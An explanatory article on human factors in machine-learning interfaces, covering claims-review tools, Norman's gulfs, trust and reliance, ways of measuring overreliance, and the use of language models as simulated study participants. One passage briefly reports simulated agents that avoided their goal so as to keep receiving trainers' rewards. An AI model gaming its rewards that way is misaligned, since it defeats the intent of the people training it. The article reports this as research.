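# Human factors in interfaces for interpreting and controlling machine learning outputs

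## How a model's output reaches a person

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Most people use a model only through an interface, which here means everything through which a person sees a system's outputs and acts on them, such as a score beside a record, a chat window, a slider or an "approve" button. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines to suit them. It developed from work on cockpits and control rooms, and much of what researchers know about interfaces to machine learning comes from it and from human-computer interaction (HCI), a related field in computer science. Interpreting an output means working out what it means and whether it is right, and controlling it means changing what the system produces when the output is wrong.

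An output is whatever a model returns, from a single label to a series of actions. The simplest is a label with a score, as when a bank's model marks a card payment as suspicious with a score of 0.93. A person can take that in at a glance but can do little except agree or disagree. Generated text is harder to judge, because it can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, and because many different answers would have been acceptable. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little direction, returns a series of actions. An agent looking into an insurance claim might fetch the hospital's records, write to the provider and put a hold on the payment, and some of these actions will have taken effect before anybody reads about them. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues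 (2020) traced the special difficulty of designing for AI to two sources, the complexity of its outputs and uncertainty about what a system can do.

### One claim, from score to correction

A claims reviewer at a health insurer might open a claim and see "likely fraudulent, 80%" beside it. The reviewer reads the claim, forms a view, accepts or overrides the label, and perhaps marks what the tool got wrong. The developers use those corrections in the next round of training, so they change the scores that appear next month. This cycle is the interaction loop, and most research on these interfaces deals with some part of it.

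*Data Mining to Predict and Prevent Errors in Health Insurance Claims Processing* (Kumar, Ghani and Mei, 2010) describes a system that Accenture built to find payment errors for US insurers. Payment errors are a different problem from fraud, but the reviewer's position is much the same. Auditors had previously received claims with no hint of what might be wrong. The new screen copied the claim form they already knew, gave each claim in the queue a likelihood score, and highlighted the data fields behind the score. The linear model multiplied each feature of the claim by a learned weight and added up the products, so each field's product could serve as a measure of its influence, which the screen showed with a stronger or weaker highlight. An auditor then spent from 20 minutes to over an hour on the claim, ruled whether it was an error, picked a reason from a fixed list and could add a comment.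 The auditor could also click a highlighted field to mark it as irrelevant to the error, or an unhighlighted field to mark it as relevant.

The insurer in the study received about 5,000 claims a day and could audit about 200, so the ranking determined which claims a person would see. Kumar and colleagues gave auditors a sample of top-ranked claims, three person-days of work, and 65% contained errors, compared with 5 to 10% for rule-based searches and 2 to 5% for random audits. The gain is large, though the sample was small, and the right response to about one flagged claim in three was still to override the tool.

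The corrections were of limited use because auditors worked from the top of the list, where the model was mostly right, so their feedback mostly confirmed what it already produced. The team tried active learning, in which the system requests labels for the cases where it is least certain, but reported that the results were not very encouraging compared with random selection. An override is also ambiguous as data. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that users may judge by features that the system cannot represent, and that leaving an example out of a category does not make it a counterexample. A reviewer who clears a claim may think it honest, or may only think the fraud impossible to prove, but the button records the same thing in both cases.

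### The two gulfs

The standard vocabulary for problems in this loop comes from the psychologist Donald Norman. He started from the observation that people think in terms of what they want, while a machine's controls reflect what its mechanism makes easy to adjust. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) uses the example of a bath tap. A bather wants a certain temperature and flow, but two separate taps control the amounts of hot and cold water, so making the water hotter at the same flow means turning both at once. A single-lever tap lets the bather adjust temperature and flow directly.

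Norman identified two gulfs from such cases. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and what the interface lets them express. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what a system shows and what a person needs to judge the result. A person sets a goal, acts on it by forming an intention, working out the steps and carrying them out, and then judges the result by perceiving the display, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. Norman warned that people skip and repeat these seven stages in practice, and that someone monitoring a process often starts from the display, when an alarm goes off.

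The claims reviewer also begins from the display, where "80%" is easy to perceive but hard to interpret. Suppose the developers trained the model on past claims of which 40% were bad, about the mix Kumar and colleagues had, but only 4% of incoming claims are bad. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The training mix accounts for odds of 2 to 3, so the evidence in the claim multiplies the odds by 6. Applying the same factor to the incoming odds of 1 to 24 gives 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. (This assumes that the two sets differ only in their mix of good and bad claims.) Developers can correct for the difference, but the reviewer can't tell from the screen whether they have. On the execution side, the reviewer may want to tell the tool that a certain clinic always bills this way and to stop flagging it, but may find only two buttons, Accept and Override.

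A designer can narrow either gulf by changing the interface, and a user can narrow it by learning. Norman pointed out that help with one stage can interfere with another. Extra information for judging a result may distract from deciding what to do next, and menus that remind people of their options can make the action take more effort.

Users form a mental model of a system, a working idea of what it does, when it fails and how it responds. Norman's refrigerator had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food". He suspected that both controls adjusted a single cooling unit with one thermostat, so each affected both compartments. The instructions required a 24-hour wait to see the effect of a change. Anyone who believed the labels would turn the wrong control, and would have forgotten doing so by the time the effect showed. A claims reviewer can be worse off, because a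 false claim they approve may never be discovered.

Users build their mental models from what they can see of a system, such as its controls, displays, manuals and error messages. Norman called this the system image, and he wanted it to convey the designer's conception of how the system works. This assumes that the designer has such a conception, but nobody quite has one for a large language model, the kind of model that generates text. According to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, how and why these models produce their outputs is inscrutable to both experts and ordinary users. Norman had also noticed that a clear conceptual model is fairly easy to develop for a spreadsheet, but that for a general-purpose system the task is "complex, perhaps undoable".

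People can use a system without a full account of how it works. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, distinguish structural mental models, which cover how a system works, from functional ones, which are enough for using it. A functional model could serve the reviewer well, for example knowing that the tool is good on duplicate bills and poor on rare procedures. But people can fail to notice how incomplete their mental model is. When Vaughan, Wallach and others watched data scientists use software for explaining machine learning models, few participants could accurately describe what its charts displayed, yet they often over-trusted the software.

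### Trust and reliance

Whether the reviewer accepts the 80% depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve someone's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. The paper borrows a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. So a reviewer with forty claims to clear by five o'clock may accept every label while thinking poorly of the tool, and another may trust the tool but ignore it because it takes too long to open. Answers to a questionnaire about trust therefore don't reliably predict what people will do, and researchers have separate formulas for reliance.

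Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, as when the reviewer refuses an honest claim because of its score. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right, as when the reviewer approves a false claim that the tool had caught. Lee and See discuss both under the broader terms misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

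Lee and See wanted people's trust in automation to rise and fall with what it can do. They also described a failure that is easier to miss than overtrust, in which a person trusts a system almost equally on the things it does well and the things it does badly. A reviewer who places the same moderate trust in a tool for every type of claim will rely on it too much for some and too little for others, though their trust may look sensible on average.

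### What is different about learned systems

Word processors have gulfs too, and people can misjudge an autopilot that contains no machine learning, but learned systems add difficulties of their own. One is that their outputs vary. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) noted in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* that this conflicts with the established design rule that interfaces should be consistent. Autocomplete may suggest different words after an update, a search engine may return different results to two people, and a recognition system may react to a change in lighting or background noise that the user does not notice. A chat system can give different answers when asked the same question twice in a row, but its window shows only one answer at a time. Ziems and colleagues cite evidence that this layout hides the variation and makes it harder to judge how far to trust an answer.

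The menus in ordinary software show people what it can do. Norman valued visible options partly because they help people form an intention. An empty text box gives no such help. Ziems and colleagues count uncertainty about capabilities among the difficulties that remain as models improve. One likely reason is that each new release changes what the model can do, so a mental model based on the last version becomes outdated.

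Errors in a model's output are hard to foresee. The developer of a fraud model knows that some share of its labels will be wrong but not which ones, so they can't be blocked in advance the way a programmer can block division by zero in a calculator. Design therefore focuses less on preventing errors than on helping people catch and repair them. The errors are also often hard to notice. A program crash is obvious, but a court ruling made up by a language model has the same grammar and assured tone as a real one. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem, in which an automatic controller hides a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and argued that automatic systems should therefore fail obviously.

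### From control rooms to chat windows

Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and flight decks, and the paper's main point was that automation can enlarge the problem with human operators that its designers hoped to remove. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain this sense of "irony" as a solution that makes a problem bigger. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, plus the job of watching the machine. Skills fade without practice, so the person who must take over in an emergency has become something of a beginner, just when more than ordinary skill is needed. Experiments on vigilance had also found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge also thought that people were given "an impossible task" if they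 had to approve a computer's decisions when the computer had been installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

Not all of that applies to the claims reviewer. As long as one flagged claim in three turns out to be fine, the reviewer finds errors often enough to stay alert. The irony becomes a problem as the tool improves, because a reviewer who sees one wrong label in a thousand has few errors to find and little practice finding them. Bainbridge concluded that plants whose automation rarely fails may have to spend the most on operator training.

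Another line of work brought the user into the training process. Fails and Olsen introduced the term interactive machine learning to HCI in 2003 with Crayons, a program for teaching a computer to pick out objects in a picture, such as a hand. The user painted a few strokes on the hand and a few on the background, the program immediately showed how it divided the whole image into hand and background, and the user painted again wherever it was wrong. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues contrast these rapid, focused and incremental updates with the usual practice, in which specialists adjust a model on their own and bring the result back to the domain experts at the next meeting.

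The same article collects evidence that people do not provide labels as tirelessly as learning algorithms assume. People who taught a robot by answering its constant questions found them annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. People who trained simulated agents with rewards and penalties gave mostly rewards. This led many of the agents to avoid the goal, since reaching it ended the episode and stopped the rewards. The claims-auditing tool, with its clickable fields, belongs to this tradition.

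As models became more complex, many researchers turned to explaining them, a field called explainable AI. LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. SHAP, from 2017, uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. Vaughan and Wallach reviewed this work and found that few researchers had checked whether the techniques helped people with any task. In an experiment they ran with colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's internal weights were worse at noticing its large mistakes, probably because they had too much to look at.

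By 2019, advice on designing for AI was scattered across a dozen research communities. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* reduced 168 candidate recommendations from products, articles and papers to 18, which 49 design practitioners then tested against 20 popular products. Under these guidelines, a system should first make clear what it can do and how well it can do it. During use, it should act at a suitable moment and show information relevant to the task. When it is wrong, it should be easy to dismiss, correct and question. Over time, it should learn from the user, but change cautiously and announce the changes. A screen with "likely fraudulent, 80%" and two buttons does poorly by this standard, because it gives no reason for the label and doesn't show what an override will change.

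The study by Amershi and colleagues supports the claim that the guidelines are relevant to many kinds of product, but it did not test whether people make better decisions when designers follow them. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) later examined how a comparable handbook, the People + AI Guidebook, is used at work. Practitioners used it for teaching and for communicating across teams as well as for design, and they wanted more help with the earlier step of deciding which problem to solve.

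Most of the products in the 2019 study, which included navigation apps, music recommenders and autocomplete, had a fairly fixed purpose. Chat systems don't, so the user has to work out both what to ask for and how to word it, a difficulty that researchers call the gulf of envisioning. Agents change the user's role again. Ziems and colleagues describe a move from assistants, which wait for instructions, towards collaborators that may propose another approach or challenge an assumption. They connect this move to a dispute in 1990s HCI over whether people should manipulate software directly or delegate to it. Norman worried in 1986 that a sufficiently "intelligent" system would turn its user into a passive observer, with no control over which operations take place or how. An insurer that lets an agent investigate claims, write to providers and hold payments puts its reviewer in roughly the position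 of Bainbridge's plant operator.

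## How the interaction is studied and measured

To find out whether a new screen helps the claims reviewer, a researcher has to know what the reviewer would have decided without it. A reviewer who has already seen a claim can't judge it afresh, so researchers compare different people, or one person's work on similar claims. In a controlled experiment, they assign the versions of the screen at random, which tends to even out differences in skill. If the decisions then differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the screen.

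In a between-subjects experiment, each participant sees one version. Because people vary a good deal, detecting a modest effect may take hundreds of participants. In a within-subjects experiment, everyone sees every version, which removes much of the noise from differences between people, but what they learn from one version carries over to the next. Researchers therefore vary the order from person to person (counterbalancing). After a pilot for *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) switched from a between-subjects to a within-subjects design because participants' writing ability differed so much. Their 47 participants wrote about a short story with and without an AI suggestion. The suggestion was a complete answer in the analytical task and an outline in the creative one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the task.

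### Counting reliance

Suppose an AI labels 100 claims as valid or invalid and is right on 80 of them. The reviewer accepts 76 of the 80 right labels and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Two conditional probabilities describe this behaviour:

- Overreliance = P(accept | AI wrong) = 14/20 = 70%
- Underreliance = P(reject | AI right) = 4/80 = 5%

Because there are only two possible labels, a reviewer who rejects a wrong label automatically chooses the right one. The reviewer therefore gets 76 + 6 = 82 answers right, two more than the AI would alone.

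That margin disappears if the reviewer rejects 8 right labels instead of 4. Underreliance rises only to 10% and overreliance stays at 70%, but the pair now gets 72 + 6 = 78 right, which is worse than the AI alone. The pair beats the AI only when the reviewer rejects more wrong labels than right ones, so the break-even point here is an underreliance of 7.5%. Because right labels outnumber wrong ones by four to one, each percentage point of underreliance lowers the pair's accuracy four times as much as a point of overreliance.

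Many studies report coarser measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 experiments reported, while 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI. The reviewer with 82 right answers agreed with the AI 90% of the time, but that rate does not show whether the reviewer agreed on the right claims.

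### Answering before and after the advice

Overreliance as defined above also counts cases in which the advice changed nothing. For example, a reviewer may already believe that a false claim is valid before seeing the tool's wrong label. To separate these cases, researchers use a two-stage design in which people answer, see the advice, and answer again. The table splits the 82-point reviewer's claims by an invented set of first answers, 70 of which were right.

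| First answer | AI's label | Claims | Final answer matches the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In ten of the 14 cases of overreliance, the reviewer's first answer was already wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree, so only the 30 disagreements are informative. Two measures summarise them. Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024), is 16/20, or 80%. Relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people keep against wrong advice, is 6/10, or 60%.

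Papers calculate underreliance and overreliance with different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on teams answering questions with AI help, reports underreliance of 3.9% and overreliance of 1.7%. It defines underreliance as the share of chances for help that people missed, and overreliance as the share of initially right answers that people abandoned because of the AI's advice. The reviewer would score 4/20 = 20% for underreliance and 4/70 = 5.7% for overreliance under these definitions. Overreliance on the same 100 claims is therefore 70%, 40% (wrong advice followed among the disagreements) or 5.7%, depending on the definition.

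The two-stage design has its own drawback, because answering first changes how people treat the advice. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, participants who had to decide before seeing a recommendation made the most accurate final decisions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-stage or multi-stage procedure. Most interfaces in use, including the reviewer's, show the label immediately, so those results may understate how much people rely on the tool.

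For numerical answers, the usual two-stage measure is the weight of advice:

WOA = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a reviewer estimates an overpayment at $400, sees the tool's figure of $600 and settles on $450, the weight of advice is 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it does not depend on whether the advice was accurate.

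Some outputs cannot simply be accepted or rejected. For writing, Welzel and Vincent measured how closely each text matched the AI's suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. They also compared texts written without AI help to the same suggestion, since people writing about the same story will share some words anyway. These comparisons measure influence, which may be harmless, and the suggestions contained no errors. Where people's tastes differ, as in choosing a hotel, researchers can randomly assign an agent's preference and measure how much people's choices follow it.

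### Telling good advice from bad

A reviewer can lower their overreliance by getting better at spotting wrong labels, or just by rejecting more labels of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. They call following right advice a hit and following wrong advice a false alarm. With H and F as the two rates, and z as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

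- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d′ means the person tells right advice from wrong more reliably. A person who generally tends to accept advice has a negative c, and one who tends to reject it has a positive c. Over the 30 disagreements in the table, H is 16/20 and F is 4/10, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.1 and c is about −0.3.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the criterion with the best average results, which depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the best criterion (c) for this reviewer is ln(10/20)/1.1, or about −0.6, because the AI is wrong in 10 of the disagreements and right in 20. Moving to it would gain less than one right answer per 100 claims, so urging this reviewer to change how much they trust the tool would achieve very little. Doubling d′ and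 adjusting the criterion to match would gain about four right answers per 100 claims.

The same paper deals with the problem that participants often catch all the errors in a test with only three planted, and a catch rate of 1 has an infinite z-score. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so 3/3 becomes 3.5/4, or 0.875. The paper also counts a corrected error as a hit, the reverse of Berger and colleagues' labelling, so a negative c in this paper means a readiness to correct the AI.

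Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, which means they were also inclined to reject advice.

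*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the usual measures. The reviewer who scored 78 accepted 70% of the wrong labels, which looks like overreliance, yet would have done better by accepting every label. The paper defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI, and compares it with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks one answer.

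Four scores go into the comparison:

- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. For the reviewer it is 80.
- R, the benchmark, is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers case by case. If the information in each claim settles who is right, it is 90, since both were wrong on ten claims.
- B is what the person actually scored.
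- Rᵐ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but can choose the cases.

Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀), comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀), comes from following it on the wrong cases. The reviewer with 82 right answers sided with the AI in 20 of 30 disagreements, and the AI was right in 20, so the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is (90 − 82)/10 = 0.8. The reviewer with 78 right answers sided with the AI only 16 times, which puts Rᵐ at 86 and gives a reliance loss of 0.4 and the same discrimination loss of 0.8. The second reviewer was no worse than the first at judging claims but followed the AI too rarely.

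The benchmark is the weak point of this method. When every case is unique, nobody knows how much its details reveal about whether the person or the AI is right. The figure of 90 is based on the assumption that they reveal everything. Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound and obtain a lower bound by grouping similar cases. They reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but that this reduced performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Berger and colleagues put the AI's accuracy on that task at 87% and people's at 51%, so no interface could have made the pair much better than the AI alone.

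### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Because decisions take effort to measure, researchers who study explanations have often measured something easier. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. This directly tests their mental model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether such tests also indicate how well people decide with the system's help.

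Two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and the same simulated AI. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

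In the proxy task, 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar plates, and people trusted it slightly more. But they predicted the AI's answers equally well with both kinds of explanation, scoring 64%. Always predicting that the AI would be right would have scored 75%. In the real task, 63% instead preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Accuracy differed only when the AI was wrong, when people answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists. Because the question had two possible answers, every incorrect answer matched the AI's, so overreliance was 37% and 52%. Choosing an explanation by the ratings in the real task would therefore have let more of the AI's errors through.

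Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ in how much attention they force. In the proxy task, people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, whereas someone judging a plate of food can glance at the AI's recommendation and move on. They replicated both experiments with the same main results. The evidence still comes from one artificial nutrition task, and the reversal was in people's preference and trust. The proxy task failed to reveal a difference in accuracy, but it did not point to the wrong explanation.

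### Watching people and asking them

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they work, which can reveal why they made a decision. Buçinca and colleagues held such sessions with 11 people and found that those who liked the explanation showing similar plates treated the plates as data supporting the answer. Eight of the 11 preferred that explanation, as people had in the proxy task but unlike those who had made the same decisions in silence. The researchers suspect that speaking made participants study the explanations more closely. Think-aloud sessions can therefore uncover misunderstandings that scores would miss, but they give a poor estimate of how often people check an output when they work in silence.

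Interviewing people after a task interferes with it less, but relies on their memory and their insight into their own behaviour. For example, many of the same participants said that errors were easier to spot with the similar plates, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw those plates.

Surveys reach more people and are the natural way to study attitudes such as trust, or how much effort a task seems to take. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review included ratings of this kind. Ratings become a problem when researchers use them instead of measuring behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chat assistant with a graphical display for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", or people's stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. This measure may help predict whether workers will open the tool,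 but it cannot show whether they would catch its mistakes.

Researchers can also test an interface before the system behind it exists. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person produces the outputs while participants believe they are using a machine. This is an inexpensive way to learn what people ask for and where they get stuck. It is much less useful for studying reliance, because the hidden person makes human mistakes and may be unable to imitate a machine's, such as a fluent but invented court ruling. Scripted outputs have a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis found that 7 of the 22 experiments simulated the AI in some way, and they warn that people may behave differently with a real one.

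### Who takes part, and how often the AI fails

Lay people, many of them recruited online, took part in 20 of the 22 experiments. They are easy to find in large numbers (the average was about 309 per study), but they have little at stake and often do not know the subject. Professionals are harder to find. One of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used contains 5,040 judgments from only ten experienced endoscopists, so it is better evidence about those ten doctors than about the profession. Findings about general habits, such as skimming an explanation, may carry over from lay people to professionals more safely than findings about detecting errors, which depends on knowing the subject.

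Online participants may also use their own AI tools. In a study of AI assistance, this contaminates the group that is supposed to work without AI. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of their 54 recruits for apparently pasting in text from outside tools, and they cite an estimate that 33 to 46% of crowdworkers use language models for writing tasks.

To see how someone handles 20 wrong outputs from a tool that is right 99% of the time, a researcher would have to show them about 2,000 cases. Experiments therefore use tools that fail much more often, like the nutrition AI, which made six errors in 24 plates. Joint accuracy depends heavily on the error rate chosen. If the reviewer's overreliance stayed at 70% and underreliance at 5% with a tool that was right 99% of the time, the pair would be right on about 94% of claims, five points below the tool alone. These rates would probably change, though,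 since research on vigilance suggests that people check less when errors are rare.

Short sessions add a similar uncertainty. Participants in the nutrition experiments spent an average of 7 or 10 minutes with the AI, while a claims reviewer might use the same tool for years. People may examine a new display with unusual care, or be unusually impressed by it, and either effect can wear off. Raees and Papangelis write that how reliance develops over time is under-explored. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that trust in an AI teammate tends to fall with time, because people overestimate the AI at first. These problems remain when researchers pool many experiments into one average effect, since most of the experiments share them.

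### Usage logs and field trials

Researchers can avoid an artificial setting by studying logs of ordinary use. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, to study how people respond when an assistant disagrees with them. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant clearly challenged one of their positions, compared with 8.2% after it endorsed one.

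However, the challenges were not randomly assigned, so the two sets of conversations also differed in topic and length. Users left slightly more often after a challenge, and those who closed the window in annoyance left no reply to count. The logs also don't show whether a silent user was persuaded or had stopped caring. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that developers should confirm that a signal from logs measures what they think it does before they train a system to improve it.

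A field trial uses random assignment in people's real work, so researchers can measure a tool's effect instead of relying mainly on users' expectations. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

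METR (2026), which ran that trial, started a larger one in August 2025, but more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. For the same reason, 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once, which made their time on any one task hard to define. Returning programmers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing programmers and tasks are those that AI would speed up most.

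This problem grows as AI tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants cannot pick. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop people from holding back tasks but probably drive more of them away.

### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models to simulate participants. This works best for finding faults in a study before anyone takes it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated participants from a chosen population and lets researchers read the participants' reasoning to check whether it reflects the intended meaning of a question. If a simulated participant misreads a question, the researcher can reword it, which does little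 harm even if real people would have understood the original.

Using simulated answers as findings is riskier, partly because convincing answers are weak evidence that the estimated effects are correct. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from a real experiment on climate messages in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regression did, but their errors in estimating how much the messages changed people's answers were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects worse in 8 of 9 comparisons. The models were small and are now old, but the distinction between realistic answers and accurate effects applies to any model, and it matters for interface experiments because they try to measure effects.

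In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested whether language models simulating users could replace human participants in studies of reliance on AI. In the human study they used for comparison, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best simulated participant was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points on how often people relied on the AI. It was off by 8.3 points on how reliance differed between subject areas, such as mathematics and law, while assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu used only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, which were far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

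Huang's study used much newer models, and its results were more mixed. One simulated user, a version of GPT-6, pushed back after 27.1% of challenges and 27.1% of endorsements, so it responded to whether the assistant was right rather than whether the assistant disagreed. When the assistant endorsed a position that was judged mistaken, this simulated user disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In some conversations it even corrected the claim it was supposed to hold. This is a serious defect for research on overreliance, which depends on people failing to notice errors. Another GPT model and two Claude models responded to disagreement more as real users did, though they pushed back far too often overall. Language models also judged the replies, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

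The choice of simulator can also change a system's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-service agent on retail tasks. Replacing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. With real customers in the United States, on a smaller set of tasks, the agent succeeded 45% of the time. On tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31% of real customers. Part of that gap may be luck, because the researchers chose those tasks for the failures. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, missing their real success rates by an average of 20 points, compared with 12 points for speakers of Standard American English.

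In a small study closer to interface work, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o, an older model, with 30 people in a test of software that learns a person's writing preferences. This model also failed to simulate people accurately, because its writing and judgments showed hints of bias and a lack of depth.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) accept simulated participants for exploring ideas but not, on their own, for confirming them. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. At the upper rate, a designer who tested ten useless explanations on simulated participants might conclude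 that about eight of them worked.

Statistical calibration uses real participants to measure a simulation's error and correct for it. In the simplest version, a researcher runs 2,000 simulated trials and finds an overreliance of 40%. Real people also take part in a random 200 of those trials, and their overreliance is 60% where the simulation gives 42%. The researcher adds the 18-point gap to the original 40% and reports 58%. The correction holds if the 200 trials represent the rest and the human participants represent the intended users. The simulated trials add more precision when the model's answers correlate strongly with people's. If the correlation is weak, the estimate is hardly more precise than one from the 200 human trials alone.

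## Showing how sure the system is

A confidence figure, such as the "80%" on the claims reviewer's screen, should help the reviewer decide which labels to check. It describes one output, whereas accuracy describes a system's whole record. A tool that is right on 90% of claims can give one claim a confidence of 99% and the next 55%, so the reviewer can spend more time on the second. This works only if the figures match how often the tool is right and the reviewer reads them as intended.

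### Where the figure comes from

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If a fraud model gives a claim 2.0 for "fraudulent" and 0.6 for "valid", the results before division are 7.4 and 1.8, so the probability of fraud is 7.4/9.2, or 80%. This calculation does not ensure that 80% of the claims given that probability turn out to be fraudulent.

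A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to measure a model's confidence in its answers. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gives A 0.45 and the other three letters a combined 0.30, its confidence in A is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

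In longer text, a developer can score each word's uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of a word's pieces. Three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give the word a probability of 0.71 and an uncertainty score of 0.29.

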